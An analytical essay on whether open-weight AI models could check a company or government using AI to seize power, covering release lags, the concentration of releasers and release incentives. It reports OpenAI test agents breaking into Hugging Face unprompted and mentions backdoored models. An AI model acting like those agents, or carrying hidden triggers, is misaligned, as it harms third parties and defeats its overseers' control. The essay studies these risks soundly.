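# Open AI Models as a Check on Power: Dependence on a Few Releasers Who Can Stop

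## How open models could check a dominant AI actor, and what the argument assumes

An AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Its developer trains the model by running it on huge amounts of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model without further help from the developer.

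Most people never handle a model's weights, because they use an app that sends their questions to the developer's data centre and returns the answers. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service. The owner can change it, monitor how people use it, turn customers away or shut it down. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. Companies often call such models "open source", though many programmers define that term more strictly.

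A newspaper that downloads an open-weight model can run it on its own machines without sending data to the developer. It can also change the model through post-training (further training after the first broad stage), for instance on examples of the work it wants done. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer ban users or withdraw the model, and anyone can remove the model's safeguards and pass copies on.

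AISI worries about this because criminals can download models too. Others see the same fact as a protection. They reason that if many people hold capable models that nobody can take back, no single company or government can use AI to dominate everyone else.

Suppose a president loses an election and decides to stay in office. Until now, this has required the cooperation of many people who could refuse, such as soldiers to surround the parliament, officials to hide the vote count and technicians to cut off the opposition's communications. Far fewer people would have to obey if the president alone controlled AI systems that could break into the election authority's network, read the opposition's messages and keep the ministries running through a general strike. With capable open-weight models, the election authority, the courts and the newspapers could search their networks for intruders, fix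 security flaws and expose forged documents. The attempt might then fail, or the president might expect it to fail and not try.

Here, "the leading actor" means the company, government or group whose AI advantage might let it seize or entrench power. "The check" means the claimed ability of widely held open-weight models to stop or deter that actor. "The frontier" means the capability level of the best models that exist at a given time.

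Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined seizures of power of this kind in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report from the research group Forethought. One danger they describe is exclusive access, where only a small group can use a powerful system. *The coup that arrived early*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this has already begun. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and opened only to selected organisations. The comparison is a stretch in one respect, since Anthropic announced the model publicly and AISI tested it, but Anthropic still decided who could use it.

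### Five premises

The check works only if five things are true:

1. Capable weights reach many hands.
2. New releases keep pace with the leading actor.
3. The people who hold the weights can run them, lawfully and in practice.
4. A model behind the frontier still helps against an actor at the frontier.
5. The model serves its holder and not its maker.

Capable weights reach many people today, but running them is harder. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than any home computer has. Companies, universities and states can run such a model, and others can rent the machines or pay a hosting firm. The price need not stop them, since AISI put the cost of one long simulated cyberattack at about $85 with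 Anthropic's closed Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. People who want to run a model at home have to settle for a smaller and weaker one, though the research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less (*Open-weight models*).

The argument assumes that the model serves its holder, which is hard to verify. A maker could train in a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen trigger, and the election authority would then be relying on a model whose behaviour somebody else can change.

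The premises about pace and about trailing models depend on each other. Releases could fall far behind without harm if a two-year-old model were still enough to protect the election authority, but if a model two months behind is already useless, hardly any open-weight release has ever kept pace. Much of the disagreement about the check is over how far behind a model can be and still offer protection, and there is little evidence to settle it.

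Some evidence came by accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site from which people download open-weight models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself, as The Next Web reported in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 was useful even though it was months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs do. The incident is also limited as evidence because OpenAI had not ordered the attack. A leading actor that attacked deliberately would use far more computing power and keep trying.

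Perhaps the holders of open models who matter are states. The forum post *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* asks what governments could do with open models one year behind the frontier, given their armies, hackers and computers, if they feared a permanent shift in world power. They could probably do a good deal. But this check differs from the one in the election example, because a rival state may restrain a leading country from outside and do nothing for that country's own courts and newspapers.

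### Who makes the argument, and who doubts it

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, is its most prominent advocate. In a 2024 blog post quoted in Fortune (2025), he wrote that open source would keep power out of the hands of a small number of companies. He made the argument much more fully on 10 August 2026 in the essay *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer (superintelligence being AI well beyond human ability), he argues, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. He likewise argues that one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair every system.

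Zuckerberg concludes that safety comes from a balance of power. He does not think a single benevolent superintelligence is possible, because people's values conflict and no system could favor all of them at once. He thinks the most dangerous course is for leading companies to keep their powerful models to themselves, since no other system could then check them. He also touches on most of the argument's premises. He opposes restrictions on foreign open models, and he defends distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. He wants AI agents to share the goals of their users rather than those of the companies that made them.

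The word "everyone" is a problem because both sides in the courtroom example have equally good lawyers, while people who rely on open-weight models have an older model than the dominant actor. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg calls even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable". He is writing there about competition between companies and between countries, but such a lead would presumably also help someone trying to seize power.

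He also concedes that once AI systems can improve themselves, one of them could find ways to get a hundred times more intelligence out of the same electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computing power. His remedy is for Meta, other frontier companies and cloud firms to build so much computing capacity that most of it can serve ordinary people's goals. Whether or not this works, it depends on companies with giant data centres, and people who have downloaded weights play almost no part in it.

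Another of his proposals is hard to reconcile with the election example. He wants AI companies to give the government new models before training is finished, so that it can repair critical systems early. He believes this would not upset the balance between government and citizens. But if the government is the leading actor, it would have every new model before the public did.

Most of what Zuckerberg promises is a service that Meta would run, not model weights. ABC News reported in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) that Meta did release the weights of a model, Muse Glimmer, on the day of the essay, but it was a lightweight model for personal computers. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, objects that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between central control and distribution by Meta. This is a fair complaint about the essay,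 but it does not weaken the argument that open models could check a dominant AI actor, because that argument does not depend on Meta being the distributor.

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, argues on political grounds in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) that a company that controls access to frontier AI can come to see itself as the technology's governor as well as its builder. He grants that many leaders of these companies are thoughtful, but replies that good intentions are not a system of government. This is a reason to want a check on these companies, but it doesn't establish whether open-weight models can supply one.

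People who doubt this argument mostly start from the risk of misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper from the think tank CFG, rejects openness as a default and proposes tiers of release, in which a developer may open a model only as far as a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety allow. A model capable enough to help check a leading actor is also capable enough to worry an assessor, so this rule might restrict the models needed for the check.

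### How far open models trail

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it. The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, put the average at four months for January to May 2026. Epoch AI had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch measures capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. The index gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and predicts the model's score as

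score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. Epoch fits all the C, D and s values together to match the recorded scores as closely as possible. This can put models on the same scale even if they have not all taken the same tests.

Epoch calculated the lag for each day in the period. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date. To test significance, Epoch resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. The open model counted as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher,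 the lag rose from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras. Using benchmarks typical of each era, it measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began it. OpenAI's o1-preview began the era of "reasoning" models in September 2024, and an open model from DeepSeek matched it 8.5 months later. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six. The study concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

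Three eras are few data points for a trend. The method also measures how long open models take to pass a fixed closed model, while that model's developer keeps releasing newer ones. By the time Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 beats Anthropic's Fable 5 on their own composite score, yet they prefer Fable 5 for daily work. Developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, so that its score overstates its ability.

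GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how much the choice of test matters. Several groups compared it with earlier closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI each ran their own evaluations.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched or passed | Lag | Source |
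|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | AISI |
| Composite of agent benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Long simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months | AISI |

The shortest lag comes from an index that gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. scaling01 considers this index more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability. The longest lag comes from AISI's simulated attacks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 through step 11 of that attack, then stalled. AISI has only a few such simulations and treats them as weaker evidence than its short tasks. Still, Kimi K3's lag also varies by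 measure, with scaling01 placing it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score.

Hacking matters a good deal for this check because a leading actor would probably use it, and its opponents would have to defend against it. AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had narrowed to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The estimates of the lag in general capabilities are older, and closed developers have released stronger models since then.

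All of these figures measure the time since the frontier stood where open models stand now. The election authority has more need to know how long the president's newest system will go unmatched. scaling01 tried to estimate this for Mythos Preview by extending the trend lines of Chinese developers, who make the strongest open models. Moonshot would match it after about 8.6 months and Z.ai after 8.8, while the trend for Chinese models as a whole gives 11 months. These are extrapolations, and they start from a converted score because Epoch had no score for Mythos Preview. They are longer than the backward-looking figures largely because Mythos Preview was a jump in capability. A leading actor that speeds up can therefore pull further ahead of open models even if releases continue as before.

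Outsiders cannot score a model that its owner keeps entirely to itself, however good the benchmark, and Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low for this reason. A leading actor can use its own model as soon as training ends, while everyone else has to wait for a release, and that wait can be long. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as they suppose, the public waited 114 days for the related model Fable 5. Adding those 114 days to Epoch's four months gives a lag of nearly eight months.

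### A lasting stock and a continuing flow

AISI calls weights that people have already downloaded a dependable base, because the provider can neither change nor retire them. New weights come from releasers, the organisations that train models and publish the weights. A halt means that releasers stop publishing new open-weight models near the frontier, by choice or because they are ordered to.

If releasers stop publishing open models, the models they have already released remain in use. A newspaper that has a copy of one can keep using it, and it works as well as before. Capable weights are still in many hands, but new releases no longer keep pace with the leading actor. This change is easy to overlook because no one loses a model they already have.

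If open releases halt, the lag grows by a month for every month that the leading actor keeps improving. Starting from Epoch's figure of four months, a year-long halt would make the lag sixteen months. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI's models gain about 14 points a year on the index, so a gap of 8 points would grow to 22, which is the distance on Epoch's scale between the GPT-4o of November 2024 and the Kimi K2.6 of April 2026. scaling01 also says that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader four months ahead can handle tasks twice as long, and a leader sixteen months ahead can handle tasks sixteen times as long. People who already have the open weights can slow the growth of the gap somewhat by post-training them.

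All of this assumes that every releaser near the frontier stops. If one stops and another of equal strength continues, the lag barely changes. The releasers could each stop for their own reasons, or they could stop through a common cause, a single event such as a government order that stops several of them at once.

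## How few organisations release the strongest open models

If one releaser stops, the damage depends on how good the remaining releasers' models are. One can measure this by recalculating the lag without a given releaser or group of releasers. The increase in the lag is how much open models depend on those left out. If leaving out a small group makes the lag much longer, open models depend on few releasers.

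*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives figures for 3 December 2026 on the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. The best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, a level that a closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. Excluding the Chinese releasers therefore lengthens the lag behind closed models from 93 days to 177, while excluding the American ones doesn't change it, because the leading open-weight model is Chinese.

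The answer can change quickly, since Amazon had released Ergo only two days before. A few weeks earlier, the gap between open and closed models depended heavily on one company's decision about one model. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 5 of its Intelligence Index, on which the best closed model scored 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. But Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The best models that people could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 32. Eight days later Moonshot put Kimi's weights on Hugging Face (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026), which cut the gap to the same closed model from 26 points to 12.

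This calculation treats the missing models as if nobody had ever released them, but if organisations actually stopped releasing models, people would keep the copies they already have.

### The field in December 2026

The table below lists recent models from the main releasers. The Elo scores come from Briefcase, a set of long office tasks that Artificial Analysis runs, and Amazon (2026) reprinted them when it announced Ergo. On the usual Elo formula, a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of direct comparisons, one 200 points ahead 76%, and one 400 points ahead 91%. A dash marks a missing figure.

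| Releaser | Model | Weights public | Size (number of weights) | Office tasks (Elo) | Other independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | – | 1672 | 46 (index v5) |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | – | 44 (older index, October) |
| Amazon (US) | Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | 1615 | 323 (Progress Index) |
| Thinking Machines (US) | Inkling 2 Small | by December 2026 | – | 1527 | – |
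| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.3 | by October 2026 | – | 1498 | 32 (index v5) |
| DeepSeek (China) | V4.1 Flash 1017 | by October 2026 | – | – | 32 (index v5) |
| Mistral (France) | Mistral Large 4 | by December 2026 | – | 1347 | – |
| Meta (US) | Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 billion | 1281 | 39 (older index, October) |
| Nvidia (US) | Nemotron 3 Ultra | by December 2026 | – | 879 | – |
| MiniMax (China) | MiniMax-M3 | by June 2026 | – | – | 44 (older index, June) |
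| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.8 | promised in July 2026 | 2.4 trillion | – | 1484 (user votes) |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | about 120 billion | – | – |

Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 in July. By October the firm had revised the index, and Kimi K3 scored 44, one point below GLM-5.3 (Aleinikov, 2026, *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3*). MiniMax-M3 scored 44 in June, before the revision, so that score doesn't put it level with Kimi K3.

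A model's size is a poor guide to its ability. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2, with 744 billion weights, scored 51, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 44. Size matters more in determining who can run a model. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, says the model uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at each step. This reduces computation, but the machine must still hold all the weights. Muse Spark Open is less than a third as large, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it runs on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. A newspaper might get more protection from a weaker model that it can run in its own office than from the best one.

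Alibaba's position is less clear. When it previewed Qwen3.8 in July, it said that it would soon publish the weights, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). The score in the table is for Qwen 3.8 Max and comes from Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In the November ranking reported in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Qwen 3.8 Max is between Kimi K3 at 1488 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1482, though such small differences count as ties. The votes measure which answers users prefer, and may not reflect whether a model could find a flaw in an election server.

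OpenAI and Google have some of the strongest closed models but do little to supply strong open ones. When Artificial Analysis chose six open models for a test of hosting firms in November 2026, the OpenAI model among them was gpt-oss-120b, by then more than a year old. Google's open models, the Gemma family, are small, and neither that test nor Amazon's comparison included one.

### How many releasers are there?

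A count of everyone who publishes model weights would be enormous, but it would be a poor measure of the supply of strong models, because even a student can post-train a downloaded model and upload the result. Many publishers start from someone else's model. Xinhua reports that AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, built its latest regional model on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped releasing open models, AI Singapore would need a new starting point for its later models.

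Hosting companies add to the impression of variety. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) tested 103 hosted services, which together ran just six models from five organisations: Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Meta and OpenAI. In 24 cases the hosted model scored significantly worse than the copy Artificial Analysis ran itself, so customers may get a weaker model than the one released.

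A more useful count includes only organisations whose models are close to the best open one, but the result depends on how "close" is defined. On the office tasks, only Amazon is within 100 Elo points of Moonshot, which makes two organisations. A limit of 200 points adds Thinking Machines and Z.ai. DeepSeek has no score on this test, but it probably belongs with them because it tied with Z.ai on version 5 of the index, and including it would bring the count to five. A limit of 400 points also adds Mistral and Meta.

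The number of organisations with a strong open model also shrinks as the tests get harder. On GDPval, a test of professional work that Amazon ran itself, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 89.0, and even the weakest open model in the comparison, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 78.7. On Terminal-Bench Science, which has AI agents carry out research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 35.7%, Ergo 21.3% and GLM-5.3 5.7%, and none of the other open models got much above 3%. Artificial Analysis found a similar drop on its own version of the test, with 34% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 13% for DeepSeek's model and less than 10% for most of the rest. If defending a country's institutions against a frontier attacker is more like the research tasks than the office work, perhaps only two releasers matter. Both also trail the best closed model in Amazon's comparison, which solved 70.2% of the research tasks.

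It is unclear whether Ergo or Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead. Amazon reports that Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65.4 to 58.6 on software tasks drawn from its own businesses. Amazon kept these tasks out of the training data, which is an advantage over public benchmarks, but it also wrote the tasks and chose the comparison. Agent Arena, an outside ranking, is less favourable to Ergo, placing it fourth among open models and only four points above Inkling 2 Small, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

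### Who could replace the leader?

The lead among open models changes hands often, which suggests that if Moonshot stopped today, several other organisations could publish a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro within a year. In mid-June 2026 Z.ai led and Moonshot's best model was fourth, eight points behind. Less than six weeks later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 and took first place. Releasers can also lose ground. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed frontier when it was released in 2024, by Raschka's measure, but the company's Muse Spark Open now trails the best Chinese models by a wide margin.

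Amazon would need about three months to get from Ergo's level to that of Kimi K3.1 Pro if it moved at the same pace as closed developers, who took 84 days. However, Ergo is the first open-weight model Amazon has built itself, and one release doesn't establish a pace. Mistral Large 4 scores slightly higher on the office tasks than Anthropic's closed Opus 4.8, which Artificial Analysis judged in July to be comparable to Kimi K3. If that one test is a fair guide, Mistral is months rather than years behind Moonshot. Meta's open model is weaker, but its closed Muse Wonder ranks fourth on Arena, above every open model.

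A reasonable guess is that eight organisations could replace Moonshot: Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Amazon, Thinking Machines, Meta and Mistral. The evidence is thin for MiniMax and Alibaba in particular. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could also replace it at once by publishing the weights of a model they already have, so more organisations could do so than are likely to.

### What downloads measure

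Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, reported in July 2026 that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over the previous year, more than any other country's. In March, Alibaba's models had more user-made variants than Google's and Meta's combined. Xinhua was celebrating these figures, but it attributes them to Hugging Face.

Download counts show what people use. A small model that fits on a laptop will attract far more downloads than one that needs terabytes of memory, even if the large one is much better. Automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, while a hosting company can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. An older model may also stay popular because people have already built software around it. A popular model is therefore not necessarily a good one, and a releaser could have a tiny share of downloads while being the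 only one near the frontier.

The makers of the thousands of models that descend from Qwen also depend on Alibaba. If it stopped releasing Qwen models, none of them would get a newer one to build on.

### Causes that several releasers share

Even an accurate count of strong releasers can make the supply look safer than it is, because a common cause could stop several at once. The most obvious is action by a government they share. Of Moonshot and its eight possible replacements, five are Chinese, three are American and one is French. A single order under China's export rules could stop all five Chinese companies, including Moonshot, the current leader.

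The US government could stop American companies from releasing open models. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended worldwide access to its closed Mythos and Fable models after the Trump administration imposed export controls (Chang, 2026, *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*). A similar order on open weights could cover Amazon, Meta and Thinking Machines at once, which would leave Mistral, 325 Elo points behind Moonshot on the office tasks.

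Chips are another shared dependency. Chinese developers are adapting their models fully to Chinese-made chips, according to a report from the brokerage Donghai Securities cited by Chang. This protects them from American export controls, but a production problem at a few Chinese chipmakers could then slow them all. Amazon has a separate source because it designs its own chips. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Amazon optimised Ergo for those chips, and it is unclear how easily other people will initially be able to run the model on their own machines.

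Releasers may also have trained their models on the outputs of the same teacher models. Moonshot has been accused of distilling Kimi K3 from a closed model. If several releasers rely on the same two or three closed models, the owners could slow them all by restricting access to those models. A fund with stakes in several releasers might also press each of them to sell access to its next model instead of giving the weights away. A slump in AI investment could leave all of them short of money at once.

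A government order can end releases overnight, whereas a lack of chips, teacher models or money would more likely delay new models and make them weaker.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five releasers work under one government, and each has a 30% chance of stopping in the next year for reasons of its own. If those reasons are independent, the probability that all five stop is

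0.3^5 = 0.00243, or about 0.24%.

Now add a 15% chance that the government orders all five to stop. Either the order comes, or it doesn't come and all five happen to stop anyway:

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.3^5 = 0.152, or about 15.2%.

The risk is now more than sixty times as high, and almost all of it comes from the government order. Making the companies more committed to openness would hardly help. If each company's own chance of stopping fell from 30% to 10%, the total risk would fall only from 15.2% to 15.0%. Adding a sixth releaser under the same government, with a 40% chance of stopping on its own, would lower the original 15.2% only to 15.1%.

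If the sixth releaser is beyond that government's reach and makes its decision independently, the result is very different. All six stop with probability

0.4 × 0.152 = 0.061, or about 6.1%.

Adding one foreign releaser reduces the chance that all releasers stop by more than adding any number of domestic ones. But its decision may not be independent of theirs, because an AI-assisted attack that led one government to order a stop could lead another to do the same. Suppose the foreign releaser, the sixth in the group, has a 40% chance of stopping without a domestic order and an 80% chance with one. The probability that all six stop is then 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.3^5 × 0.4, or about 12.1%, and most of the benefit of adding the foreign releaser is lost.

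The sixth releaser's models also have to be good enough to matter. If releasers stop independently of one another, there is a 9.1% chance that the sixth is the only one left. If it were in Amazon's position in early December, open models would start out about six months behind the closed frontier instead of three. If its best model were more like Nemotron 3 Ultra, releases would continue but would be little use against a leading actor.

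A complete halt is much less likely than losing the strongest releaser. With the same invented numbers, the best of the original five has a 40.5% chance of stopping, either by its own choice or because of the order (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.3). If it stops by its own choice, the damage depends on how much weaker the runner-up's models are.

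## Why companies release model weights and why they stop

Even without a government order, a company can choose to stop releasing model weights. How likely it is to stop depends mostly on what it gains and gives up by publishing them.

By the time a company decides whether to publish a model, it has already paid for the training and can't get that money back. It can still lose future sales, because other firms can host the published weights and sell access to them, and large customers can run the model themselves. On purely commercial grounds, a company should publish if

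B > s × R,

where R is what it would earn from selling access if it kept the weights private, s is the share of those earnings it would lose by publishing, and B is the value of everything it gains in return.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company could earn $100 million from a model and would lose 40% of that by publishing the weights. The gains from publishing would have to exceed $40 million. If its next model could earn $1 billion, the same 40% loss would raise that threshold to $400 million, and benefits such as publicity probably don't grow tenfold from one model to the next. The company might therefore publish the weaker model and keep the stronger one private without having changed its mind about openness. It might publish the stronger one a year later, when customers have moved on to something better and the company has less revenue to lose.

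If companies reason like this, the more successful a releaser becomes, the more likely it is to keep its best model closed. The inequality leaves out training costs, but a company that earns too little from its open models may be unable to pay for training another. Its releases would then end even though it never decided to keep its models closed.

### What a company gains

A company can hurt its competitors by releasing a free model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, and if hosting firms offer something similar for little more than the cost of running it, the two companies have to cut their prices or lose customers. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) notes that the stock market valuations they hope for depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. A company that makes its money elsewhere can afford to start such a price war.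 Meta, for example, took in $59.36 billion from advertising in one quarter, according to the trade site PPC Land. But once a releaser starts selling access to its own models, its free model competes with its paid one, and this motive largely disappears. The tactic also fails if the free model is so far behind that customers would rather pay for a better one.

Open weights attract developers too, who build tools around a model, find its faults and recommend it to others. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and, according to the blog Interconnected, attracted so little interest that the company decided to open its later ones. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found that the open Kimi models were good and cheap for coding, and in July 2026 Kimi K3 reached the front page of the New York Times. Openness may also help with hiring, since researchers can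 show outsiders what they have built, but the evidence is thin. Meta was the best-known Western releaser in 2025 and still offered pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars when it rebuilt its AI team, according to the newsletter article *Life After Llama*. A company needs this attention less once it is famous, and a mediocre model won't attract much of it.

Some releasers make money from the hardware that runs models. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computers through their cloud businesses, and Nvidia makes the chips in many of those computers. Axios describes Nvidia's open Nemotron models as a bet that customisable AI will increase demand for its chips and software. Nvidia benefits whichever company hosts the model, as long as the host uses Nvidia's chips. A cloud company has a weaker reason to publish, because customers can take the weights to a competing cloud. It will stop publishing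 if it expects to win more business by being the only company to offer the model.

A shortage of chips can also make openness attractive. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights allowed firms with spare machines to serve those customers instead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told the magazine that this makes use of capacity that other people have paid for and built. Moonshot can still keep some of the revenue, because its licence requires large hosting firms to make a deal with it first. In the inequality, the shortage reduces R, since Moonshot can't sell what it has no machines to run, and the licence reduces s.

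This motive weakens once a company has enough chips of its own. American export controls, which are meant to hold Chinese AI developers back, therefore give those developers a reason to release their models openly. Chan doesn't think the controls fully explain Chinese openness, but he says that limited computing power makes openness more attractive. If he is right, lifting the controls or the success of Chinese chipmakers could lead to fewer open models.

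Finally, releasing weights may improve a company's standing with its own government. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI, and a Chinese company that publishes its weights can say it is answering that call. In the United States, Zuckerberg presents Meta's open models as the answer to Chinese ones. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that this gives Meta a political argument for government support. The benefit lasts only as long as the government approves of open models. If officials in Beijing came to believe that open models helped foreign rivals, or officials in Washington that they helped hackers, a company could improve its standing by keeping its weights private.

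### Meta from Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta began releasing its Llama models in February 2023. Nolan recounts that they gave Meta influence over how other developers worked, while its rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. In his 2024 letter in favour of open source, Zuckerberg explained that releasing models didn't undercut Meta's revenue because selling access to them was not its business. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology the way it already depended on Apple's phones. Meta had so little revenue to lose from a release at the time that almost any benefit was enough to justify one.

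Zuckerberg also predicted in that letter that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from 2025 onwards, but they did not. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and critics alleged that its training data contained answers to the benchmarks. In June, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. Zuckerberg then wrote in another public letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* identified this as a change of policy at the time.

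Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from the new team, on 8 April 2026 but kept its weights private. It came fourth on the Artificial Analysis index. People could use it for free in Meta's apps, and selected partners tried it through an API, which lets other companies' software use a model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would later include new open models. For the moment, the many developers who had built on Llama had no successor to move to.

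Meta returned to open releases on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, a lightweight model with 30 billion weights that it distilled from the closed Muse Spark. It also said it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. This second announcement mattered more, because Muse Spark 1.2 was then the most advanced model Meta had on the market.

Meta took 66 days to release Muse Spark Open, which came out on 15 October. In the meantime, on 2 September, it released the stronger Muse Spark 1.3. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish that model's weights. On 12 October, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, which it called its most capable models yet. It offers them only through its API and to users of Muse Code, its programming tool (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

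In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thinks Muse Spark Open is almost certainly version 1.2 with additional safety training, which lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by about one point. Meta had kept its promise, but by then the model was two releases behind Meta's best.

Wang said that month that Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). Meta's open models were supposed to be the best in the industry in 2024, but the company now offers them as an alternative to its own best models.

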